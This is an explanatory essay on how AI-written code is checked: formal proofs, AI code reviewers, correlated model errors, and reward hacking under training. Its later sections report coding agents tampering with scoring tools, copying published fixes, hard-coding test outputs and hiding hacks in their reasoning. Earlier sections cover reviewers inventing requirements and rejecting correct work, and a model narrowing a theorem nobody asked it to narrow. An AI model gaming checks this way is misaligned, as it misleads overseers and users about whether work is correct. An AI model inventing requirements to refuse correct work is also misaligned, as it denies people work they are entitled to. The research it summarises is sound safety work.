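One large piece of AI-verified software is lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes how Claude produced it. Claude wrote a readable Lean version, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then proved theorems about it. An optimized version and a proof that it matches the readable one were still in progress.

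The main theorem is that decompressing compressed data returns the original data, at every compression level. According to AI Engineer (2026), the proof took 32,000 lines. The theorem originally applied only to data smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes). Nobody had asked for this limit, but Claude chose it because it made the proof easier. Someone who heard only that the library was "verified" wouldn't know about the limit without reading the theorem.

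The theorem also doesn't guarantee compression, which is the reason people use the library. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. The tests rule that out for lean-zip, so the proof doesn't replace them.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent doing the fuzzing wouldn't know the code was verified. In about 105 million runs, the agent found no memory faults in the verified code. Lean's design prevents many memory faults even in programs without proofs, so the theorems don't fully explain this result.

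The agent did find two faults outside the verified part. One was in the code that opens ZIP archives, which had no proofs. A 156-byte file could be labeled as containing several exabytes of data, and the program would run out of memory trying to make room for it.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. If n was the largest number the computer could hold, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the program could write far more data than it had space for. The proofs about lean-zip assume that the runtime works, as do all proofs about Lean programs.

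Earlier verified software had faults in similar places. In 2011, researchers tested CompCert, a verified C compiler, and found faults in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimizations. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, which keep shared data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or make them return wrong results. None were in the protocols that the proofs covered, and most were where verified code met unverified code, for example when a system sent messages or saved data to disk.

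Such boundaries still need testing, and the amount of checking depends more on how much code is unverified than on how long the proof is. If an agent verifies the core of a large application but not its hundred connections to other services, someone has to check each of those connections.

### Proofs that establish too little

A proof can cover all of the code and still establish very little about it. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a published system in which a model writes programs in Dafny and then translates them into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval's short exercises, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 samples.

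Of the accepted samples, 94.7% had no postconditions, so Dafny had checked that these programs would finish and wouldn't, for example, read past the end of a list, but not that their results were right. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a predicate (a named condition that is either true or false) or function defined in the specification, compared with 2.7% and 2.3% on two other benchmarks.

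The prompt probably explains much of this. It included an example from the original system, and that example had no postcondition. Instead, it listed expected outputs as tests, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues consider "99.1% verified" a misleading description of the result, but they don't blame the system, which did what its designers intended.

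They also caution that a missing reference doesn't by itself make a proof meaningless. The `Max` method at the start of this section would fail their check because it spells out its postconditions without naming a predicate, yet those postconditions allow only the right answer. The check can also pass a meaningless proof, since a postcondition can name a predicate that is true of everything.

Their own example also involves the maximum of a list. In one version, the specification contains a correct predicate called `MaxCorrect`, but the method has no postcondition that mentions it. Dafny therefore has nothing to prove about the result. In another version, the method does refer to `MaxCorrect`, but the predicate accepts any number that isn't negative. In outline:

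```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, m: int) { m >= 0 }

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, m)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts this program, which returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

Vempaty and colleagues' system, VCG, rejects any component without a postcondition that refers to the specification. Even so, 124 of its 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests on one set of Rust exercises, and 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed on another. Weak specifications are a likely cause, though mistakes in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also explain some failures.

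On the second set, they also tested the specifications directly by running each postcondition as a program to see whether it accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. Of the 1,316 verified samples that had passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) passed all the checks, which also covered preconditions. A program can evidently work and have a valid proof even when its specification is faulty.

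VCG uses a model to write both the specification and the code, so a single misunderstanding can affect both, as it can when an agent writes its own tests. The proof checker can't detect this. For these short exercises, a person could read the specification in a minute or two and would often notice the problem. If nobody reads it, human time stays flat only because nobody has checked whether the specification matches the intended task.

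### How specifications grow

Kleppmann and de Moura both accept that the hard part will move from proofs to specifications. Kleppmann considers this progress, because a specification is much quicker to write than a proof. De Moura expects specification to become the core of software engineering. He adds that attempting a proof can expose a wrong assumption, because the proof gets stuck where the assumption fails.

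Specifications do get longer, though. The median specification is 16 lines in DafnyBench and 117 lines in SWE-Proof, the other benchmark in Ma and colleagues' study. SWE-Proof is based on the bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified, most of which are far shorter than 117 lines, so a person could often read the fix faster than the specification.

Even then, the proof covers a separate Python model of the required behavior, not the project's own code. Ma and colleagues asked their trained agent for both a verified model and a working fix. It fully verified 88.1% of the models, but only 72.5% of the fixes passed the projects' hidden tests.

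The projects in Vero have 2,705 specifications for 743 functions, or about 63 per project. At two minutes each, reading them would take about two hours per project. Reading can also miss errors. Ye and colleagues reviewed every specification by hand and also let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong. These proofs exposed several errors that the human reviewers had missed.

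Whether human time stays flat therefore depends on what makes a task long. If the required behavior is simple but hard to achieve, the specification can stay short. For example, a fast sorting routine has the same specification as a slow one. De Moura suggests using a simple, inefficient program as the specification and having AI prove that a faster version always gives the same results. For a port like Bun's, the old program could in principle be the specification. A proof would then cover every input, including those missing from the test suite.

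Some short specifications, such as the rule that no customer may see another customer's order, cover a lot of code. If agents can prove that all of a shop's code follows that rule, a person has to read the rule only once.

A new product with ten times as many features usually needs about ten times as much specification, and more if the features affect one another. In the shipping example, a proof could guarantee that every order over $50 ships free, but someone still has to decide what happens when a customer returns part of the order. Decisions like that take as much human time with proofs as with tests.

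As Kleppmann suggests, AI can draft the specification and explain it in plain English, which should make each of these decisions quicker. He admits that some details may be lost in the translation. A proof checker can't compare the formal version with what the customer wanted, so a person or another AI model has to do it.

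## Can AI reviewers catch the errors that AI writers make?

An AI reviewer can read a request in plain English and compare it with the finished code, which test suites, static analyzers and proof checkers can't do. It might notice, for example, that a shop's code charges for delivery when the owner promised it would be free. But the reviewer is a language model, and the writer usually is too, so both may misread the request in the same way.

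### How an AI reviewer works

Most AI reviewers examine a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code with a title and a description. The simplest reviewers make a single model call on the changed lines. More capable ones are agents with a copy of the whole project, so they can open other files, search for code that uses a changed function, and run tests. Both return comments, often ranked by severity.

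The reviewer can be more or less separate from the writer. A model can review its own work in the same conversation, with its earlier reasoning in view. It can also review the work in a new conversation, with only the result in view, much as the reviewers in the Bun port saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning. Or a different model can do the review, perhaps one from another company.

### Catch rates and costs

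The largest recent test comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* They traced 1,000 bugs that people had confirmed in 98 open-source projects, each to the pull request that introduced it. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the pull request was merged, and the other half were found later. Agents then reviewed the same pull requests without knowing that there was a bug to find. An agent got credit if one of its top five comments identified the known bug.

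| Model | Bugs that human reviewers had caught | Bugs that came to light later | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.22 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | $0.13 |

Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% overall and took about ten minutes per review. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier, caught 47.7%.

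*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures. The best reviewers it tested caught about a third of 174 known bugs, and Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, caught 8.1%. Most of the difference between the two studies probably comes from the models tested, because GPT-5 mini, which appears in both, caught 33.7% of the bugs in *CR-Bench-v2* and 33.4% of the later-discovered bugs in the table.

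Gemini Code Assist also shows why a team shouldn't judge a reviewer by whether its comments seem helpful. AI judges rated 78.0% of its comments useful, but it missed more than 90% of the known bugs.

In the half-life model, a catch rate of 71.9% raises the chance of success at the task horizon from 50% to 82%, if the agent repairs everything the reviewer catches. That is a large gain for $3, but 99% reliability requires a catch rate of 98.6%. The true catch rate may also be lower than 71.9%, because the test leaves out bugs that nobody found. The pull requests date from 2015 to 2026, so people wrote much of the code, and Claude might do better or worse on code that a similar model wrote.

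Reviewers do worse on larger changes, which is a problem for longer tasks. Yang and colleagues estimate that an increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a change's size multiplies the odds of catching the bug by 0.59. A reviewer that would otherwise catch 72% of bugs would then catch about 60%. Changes that mix source code, tests and configuration files are also harder to review.

Performance fell by up to 25.5% on another 800 tasks from two private codebases at a large company. In the open-source projects, 46.1% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 22.8% in the company's code. This difference explains about a fifth of the drop. The company's code also depended more on internal knowledge that wouldn't be in a model's training data.

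When AI reviewers miss a bug, they have usually opened the file that contains it. Six leading models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Some were misled by the writer's explanation of the code. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, the writer explained what a condition was supposed to do in both a code comment and the pull request description. The condition did something else, but every model approved the change.

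*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human reviewers anyway, because developers at large companies spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and as agents catch more faults, fewer remain for people to find. The second point is true, but it justifies dropping human review only if the remaining faults are minor, which depends on the software. Yang and colleagues would let agents work unsupervised only on narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm.

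Using an AI reviewer also takes human time. Claude Opus 5 averaged about six comments per review. At two minutes each, they take about 12 minutes to read, which at $100 an hour costs $20, nearly seven times as much as the review itself. If a longer task produces ten pull requests with that many comments each, the comments take about two hours to read. The writing agent could act on the comments without a person reading them first, but it may break correct code to satisfy a mistaken comment, as it may with static analyzers' warnings.

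### How often do reviewers reject correct code?

Yang and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms, because a comment that misses the known bug may correctly identify another one. To measure false alarms, researchers need code they have good reason to believe is correct.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve models on 114 hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each design had a correct version, which passed a simulation, and a faulty one, which failed it. The models received the specification and one version at a time and had to judge whether that version was correct, without running anything. Six of the models are shown here.

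| Model | Faulty designs accepted | Correct designs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

The 12 models erred mainly by rejecting correct work. Together, they wrongly rejected 325 designs and wrongly accepted 59. Some models misapplied Verilog's rules, such as those that determine how many bits a result has. Others invented requirements that weren't in the specification, or rejected legal code because it used a newer version of the language.

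These catch rates are much higher than those for pull requests, for several reasons. The designs are small, each has a specification, and a model that rejects most designs will automatically catch most faults. Most of the faulty versions also came from Qwen2.5-Coder, an older and weaker model than most of the reviewers. A reviewer checking the work of an equally capable model would probably find fewer of the faults.

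When most of the work is correct, even a modest rate of false alarms can make a large share of rejections wrong. Suppose 100 designs out of 1,000 are faulty. At the rates in the table, Gemini 3.8 Flash would flag all 100, along with 119 of the 900 correct ones, so more than half of its rejections would be wrong. Claude Haiku 5.5 would catch 96 or 97 of the faulty designs and wrongly reject 16 correct ones.

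Mahmud found that the answer format caused some of the false alarms. The models had to give a verdict before a reason, and the reason sometimes contradicted the verdict. Gemma 4, for instance, called one design correct and then explained why it was buggy. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%, mostly by reducing false alarms. But *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that detailed prompts can push models to find faults in correct code.

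A reviewer can also reject faulty work for the wrong reason. Mahmud checked the explanations behind correct rejections and found that 94% named the real fault. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse, rejecting 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explaining the fault in only 41% of them. If the writer acts on a wrong explanation, the real fault may remain.

Some apparent false alarms point to real faults that the tests missed. In a small pilot study, *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) had three Claude models vote on whether to accept solutions to short Python exercises. The models rejected 5% of the reference solutions from one collection and 41.7% from another. On inspection, some of the rejected solutions from the second collection were wrong.

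### Programs that fail together

Adding a second reviewer may catch more faults, but it helps less if both reviewers miss the same ones.

Engineers faced the same question decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program and the computer takes a majority vote on each result. If the versions fail independently, a majority will almost never fail at once. Airbus used a two-version system to control some of the A310's wing surfaces, and the computers disconnected if their results differed.

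Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working separately, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

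Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, while independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Programs from both universities shared faults, so what one teacher told the students doesn't fully explain them. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, so that people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

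Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment forty years later, using the same specification and AI agents in place of students. Five agent systems produced 48 working programs in three programming languages. There were 429 inputs on which more than one program failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

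Again, many of the programs contained the same mistake, across different agents and languages. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The answer depends on the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

Voting still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131 when Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs. More than half of the original average came from one program with 10,469 failures, which the other two programs in a group could outvote. Voting couldn't correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared, so the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

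*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found similar results with 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain expected under independence.

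### Do different models make the same mistakes?

These experiments compare writers with each other. A reviewer has a different job, but it could still misunderstand the problem the same way the writer did.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models, mostly using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong answers, they agreed about 60% of the time on average, compared with a third by chance. On the other, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

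Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. At about the same time, Goel and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different measure, which also accounts for the probability a model gives each answer. They also found that AI judges favor models similar to themselves.

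Kim and colleagues had one model mark other models' answers, using its own answers as the key. It marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company.

More accurate models make fewer errors, so two of them may share fewer errors in total even if their errors are more alike. Checking therefore doesn't necessarily get worse as models improve, but a team can't assume that one strong model will easily spot the few errors left in another's work.

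Judges with different designs can still make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. Both kinds of model scored essays, chatbot replies and similar texts. On the ratings where one decision model, Jev, was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

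This was not a test of code review, and some of the apparent errors may reflect scoring conventions that the human raters knew but none of the judges saw. Still, it suggests that models with different designs can make the same mistakes.

### How much does a second reviewer add?

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer misses 20% of the faults that the first one missed. Together they miss

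0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4%.

Now suppose the faults that escape the first reviewer are harder than average, so the second reviewer misses 60% of them. Together they miss

0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, or 12%.

Each reviewer is as good as before, but three times as many faults get through. In the half-life model, that lowers the success rate at the task horizon from 97% to 92%. Reaching 99% requires the reviewers together to miss no more than about 1.4% of faults. Three reviewers are enough if their misses are independent. If each additional reviewer misses 60% of what the earlier ones missed, seven are needed, and the later ones would probably miss more than 60% because only the hardest faults remain.

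The 60% here is illustrative. Kim and colleagues also measured a 60% rate, but theirs is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how likely the second model is to be wrong when the first one is.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested several models as reviewers of work written by Claude Opus 4.6. The 30 pieces included Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, and each contained five planted errors.

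In one set of reviews, Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of the 150 errors, working in new conversations without access to the ones that produced the work. A second set of Claude reviews found only eight of the 94 errors that the first had missed, while GPT-5.4 found 29 of those 94. GPT-5.4 missed 69% of the errors that Claude had missed, compared with 57% of all the errors. The two models tended to miss the same errors, but much less than two sets of Claude reviews did.

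Song also measured how much pairs of reviews overlapped. Of the errors that at least one review in a pair found, both found an average of 52.2% when Claude wrote the two reviews, and 37–46% when Claude wrote one and another company's model wrote the other.

GPT-5.4 may have added more partly because it was a better reviewer of this material. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison above is also one of the most favorable to the mixed pair. Song worked alone, tested planted errors in Korean-language material and used software to match the comments to the errors, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

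Some bugs also seem to be hard for both human and AI reviewers. In Yang and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5 missed 20% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 36% of those they had missed, though the two groups of bugs may differ in other ways. Despite this overlap, people and Claude together would have caught 82% of the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone and 72% for Claude alone.

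### Which remedies have evidence?

The clearest evidence that models catch more errors in a new conversation comes from test writing, where they caught more faults when they started afresh, without seeing the faulty code. The evidence is weaker for reviews. Song scored reviews on a scale that combines the share of errors found with the share of comments that were right. Claude scored 28.6% in a new conversation and 27.1% in the original one, which isn't a significant difference. A repeat review in the original conversation scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a review in a new one. Starting a new conversation takes almost no effort, so it is a sensible default, but the reviewer is still the same model with the same gaps in its knowledge.

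**Using a different developer's model**

Results from Song and from Nogueira and colleagues suggest that using different models helps more than running one repeatedly. Mahmud found that taking the majority verdict from five runs of the same model didn't help, because about 93% of the designs got five identical verdicts. But the second model has to be a good reviewer. In Song's experiment, the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed Claude's work no better than Claude did.

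Reviews from different models don't always catch more bugs than repeated reviews from one model. Yang and colleagues had an agent combine three reviews into one. When all three came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the combined review caught 68.0% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 53.6% of the others. When they came from three different models, two of them from OpenAI, it caught 66.8% and 52.8%. Both combined reviews cost more than three times as much as a single review, which caught 65.6% and 49.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than either when asked to report more findings and rank them, catching 71.3% and 54.0% for about the same price as a single review.

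With several reviewers, someone also has to decide how many must object before the work fails. Kadaboina's three Claude models show the tradeoff:

| Rule for rejecting a solution | Planted faults caught | Reference solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Any one model objects | 99% | 54% |
| At least two object | 98% | 27% |
| All three object | 88% | 10% |

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer without a specification can only check the code against itself, so it cannot tell when consistent code does the wrong thing. The argument is sound, but experiments have yet to show how much difference a specification makes. In Song's study, giving GPT-5.4 the original request barely changed its score, perhaps because many of the planted errors were factual mistakes and contradictions that it could recognize without the request.

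Running a program can expose a mistake that both the writer and the reviewer have made, because the result doesn't depend on what either of them expected. But in Yang and colleagues' study, only about 8% of the review agents' steps ran any code, and most of the others were reading and searching.

Claude Opus 5 ran code more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and found a few bugs that other models missed. For example, it installed the software needed to build GitExtensions, a Windows program, and showed that a required file was missing from the finished product. It also ran a video downloader on archived web pages and found that the downloader worked on only two of the nine livestream pages tested. These are individual cases, and none of these studies compared the same reviewer with and without the ability to run code.

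A team can go further and ignore any review comment that doesn't come with a failing test. A machine can rerun the test, which rules out many of the errors Mahmud found, such as a misapplied rule about the number of bits. But this rule also discards correct comments about problems that are hard to reproduce, such as data races. None of these studies measured how it would change the catch rate or the number of false alarms.

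A failing test also doesn't prove that the code is wrong. While preparing the hardware designs, Mahmud found six "faulty" versions that failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Before he removed them, they made up half of the faults that reviewers appeared to miss. Most of the failures that engineers saw from Meta's catching tests were also false alarms, though the engineers could dismiss them quickly.

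## What happens to a checker when models are trained against it?

AI developers also use checkers to train the models that write code. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the checker accepts a wrong solution, training reinforces the behavior that produced it, just as it would for a correct one.

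### Why a pass becomes weaker evidence

Suppose a model's honest attempts at a hard task pass the tests 20% of the time, while a shortcut, such as copying an answer it has found, passes 80% of the time. At first the model takes the shortcut in only 1% of attempts. If each round of training multiplies the frequency of each approach by its pass rate, the ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts grows fourfold per round. After four rounds, the model takes the shortcut in 72% of attempts. Real training is more complicated, but it also favors the approach that passes more often. On easy tasks, where honest attempts pass 95% of the time, the same shortcut would gradually disappear.

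Now consider someone who knows only that a solution passed. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 solutions are correct. The tests accept all of these and catch 90% of ordinary mistakes, but they miss every wrong solution that training has shaped to pass. If h is the share of wrong solutions shaped in this way, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a passing solution is correct:

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × [0.1 × (1 − h) + h]).

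| Wrong solutions shaped to pass (h) | Solutions that pass | Chance that a passing solution is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 94% |
| 10% | 68% | 89% |
| 25% | 73% | 82% |
| 50% | 82% | 73% |
| 100% | 100% | 60% |

The number of correct solutions is the same in every row, yet the pass rate rises from 64% to 100%. In the last row, a pass is no evidence that a solution is correct, because every solution passes and only 60% are correct. The tests would still catch 90% of ordinary mistakes, but the model no longer makes any.

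A catch rate measured on ordinary mistakes can therefore overstate how many errors the checker will catch after a model is trained against it. If a checker catches 98.6% of ordinary fatal errors, but training has shaped one fatal error in ten to get past it, its overall catch rate falls to 89%. In the half-life model, that lowers reliability at the task horizon from 99% to 92%.

### What the Qwen team found

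*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, describes this problem in training coding agents. It argues that a checker used in training must be scalable, faithful and robust. A scalable checker is practical to run on every attempt. A faithful checker measures what the user wants, not a narrow substitute. A robust checker stays reliable on unusual work and as the model gets better at exploiting it.

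Tests scale well and are fairly hard to game, but they check only a small part of what users want. AI judges also scale well and can consider the whole request, but a model can learn what earns high scores from them. Human experts' judgments reflect what users want and are hard to game, but experts can't score every attempt in a training run.

The team tried a different kind of checker for each of four kinds of work. It used tests for bug fixes and AI judges for web pages, which can run without errors and still look wrong. Training with judges that saw the code and screenshots encouraged models to write longer and longer code. The team then built a judge that tries out the page in a real browser and scores recordings of the result. Training with this judge produced better pages without making the code longer.

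For everyday programming, users' replies served as the check. An AI model read conversations between the company's engineers and a coding assistant and labeled the engineers' replies as positive, negative or neutral. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. A model trained with these labels scored 28.1% on an internal benchmark, compared with 14.8% for ordinary training on the conversations.

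For whole programs built from a description, the team used an AI agent that turned the description into a checklist, inspected the program and scored it. When given up to four versions of a program, the agent picked the one with the best test results 67.4% of the time. Earlier versions of the agent often read the code without running it, and some repaired the program before scoring it, which hid the faults.

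The clearest evidence of reward hacking comes from bug fixing. The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and blocked internet access for tasks that didn't need it. Most of the suspicious behavior that remained didn't seem to help the model pass. When the model tampered with the scoring tools, it passed 41% of the time, compared with 60% across all attempts, though it may have tampered mostly on tasks it would have failed anyway. But in the 4% of attempts where it retrieved an existing solution, it passed 72% of the time, so training would tend to make such retrieval more common.

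The team added a quality judge that removed training tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests. They also added a behavior monitor that read the record of each attempt and reduced the reward for suspicious actions, such as looking up the published fix. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer searched recent attempts for new shortcuts to add to the monitor's list.

These are the average results on three benchmarks. The last row is the sum of the other two.

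| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no flagged shortcut ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained without the monitor looked better on pass rate alone, but about two-fifths of its passes came from hacking. The team credits the improvement to the quality judge and the monitor together, but the detailed comparison is between training with and without the monitor.

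The fall to 0.56% probably overstates the improvement, because the monitor that penalized hacks during training also counted them afterwards. If the model learned a shortcut that the monitor doesn't recognize, the monitor would count the resulting passes as clean. Some of the hacked solutions may be good code, since a copied fix can be correct. But new tasks have no published fix to copy, so those passes are weak evidence of how the model would do on them.

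### Can any fixed checker stay effective?

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as a model improves. The model may learn to exploit the checker. This happened in the run without the monitor, where clean results fell sharply late in training even though the pass rate could still rise. Or the model may get nearly full marks on everything, so the checker can't distinguish good work from better work. In both cases, developers have to improve the checker before training can progress further.

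The bug-fixing results support this claim, since shortcuts survived the first round of precautions and the monitor's list kept needing additions. But the claim doesn't hold for every checker. Testing an 8-bit adder on every input leaves nothing to exploit, however capable the model is, as long as it can't alter the test. The claim applies when a checker covers only part of what people want, as is the case for most software.

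### How often do coding agents hack their tests?

Reward hacking is hard to measure because a successful hack looks like any other pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed tests to contradict the task description, so that only a hack could pass them. Models had instructions to stop and report any faulty tests. GPT-5 still passed 76% of bug-fixing tasks in which one expected result was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On short programming problems with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9%.

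Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's hacking rate from 92% to 1% on short problems with contradictory tests, but only from 66% to 54% on the matching bug-fixing tasks. Letting GPT-5 stop and ask for human help lowered the rate on the bug-fixing tasks further, from 54% to 9%. This option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less, and each request takes someone's time.

The bug-fixing figures are uncertain because some of the changed test files didn't work. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded about 17% of those tasks for this reason. Hacking should also be rarer in ordinary work, because impossible tasks leave a model no honest way to pass. But *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found some hacking on solvable problems too.

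Other experiments tie reward hacking to reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared related models and found much more hacking after reinforcement learning (13.9%) than before it (0.6%), according to figures cited in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), researchers told four models about weaknesses in their test environment, and all four learned to exploit them during training. Prohibiting the exploits delayed and reduced the hacking but didn't prevent it. In their written reasoning, the models often disguised the hacks, sometimes as precautions against hacking.

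Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave trained models new problems in an environment where the answers couldn't leak. Nearly every model searched for the answers anyway, mostly on the hardest problems, where a shortcut has the greatest advantage over honest work. Gui attributes this behavior to earlier training in environments that did leak answers. That is plausible, but tests on models that are already trained can't show where they learned it.

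### Longer tasks leave more room for hacking

SpecBench measures how the problem changes with program size. Its 30 tasks range from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Agents can see tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests check whether the features work together, as the description requires.

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but some programs failed many of the hidden ones. The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates was never more than 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 points for programs over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, and stronger models had smaller gaps.

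Deliberate hacks caused few of these failures. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its parts didn't share the information needed for combined queries. *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that failing hidden tests isn't by itself evidence of reward hacking. But for someone deciding whether to trust the program, the visible tests are just as misleading when the agent didn't hack them.

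Adding more visible tests that combined features reduced the gap for the database task from 35 points to 9, but increased the gap for a C compiler by 25 points.

The compiler task also produced the most extreme hack. The agent's "compiler" stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs and looked them up instead of translating the programs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run kept the fake compiler because its visible score was higher. The experiment involved no training, so repeatedly choosing the version with the best test score can be enough to favor a hack.

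Hacking can also save a lot of work. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, attempted hacks used 5–45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. On 15 of the 20 tasks that the researchers audited, at least one run attempted a hack, but no hack earned a reward. This suggests that carefully built checkers can resist hacking on long tasks.

Long projects often involve teams of agents, which can copy hacks from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models. When agents were told that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% hacked the tests in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's hack accepted, 94% hacked the tests. When an AI reviewer had rejected the hack, 34% of the agents that saw the hack still did so. Teams should therefore also remove rejected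 hacks from the shared record.

### Do newer models hack less?

The safety company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios, not all of them about coding. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% and 18.6% for two of Google's Gemini 4 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports from the same tests that Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, and that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%.

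Newer models seem to hack less, but the differences between developers are large and the measurements are imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5's hacking rate runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and the rate may differ on a company's own work. If the rate were 4.1%, a company that accepts one faulty result in a hundred tasks would still need another checker to catch most of the hacks.

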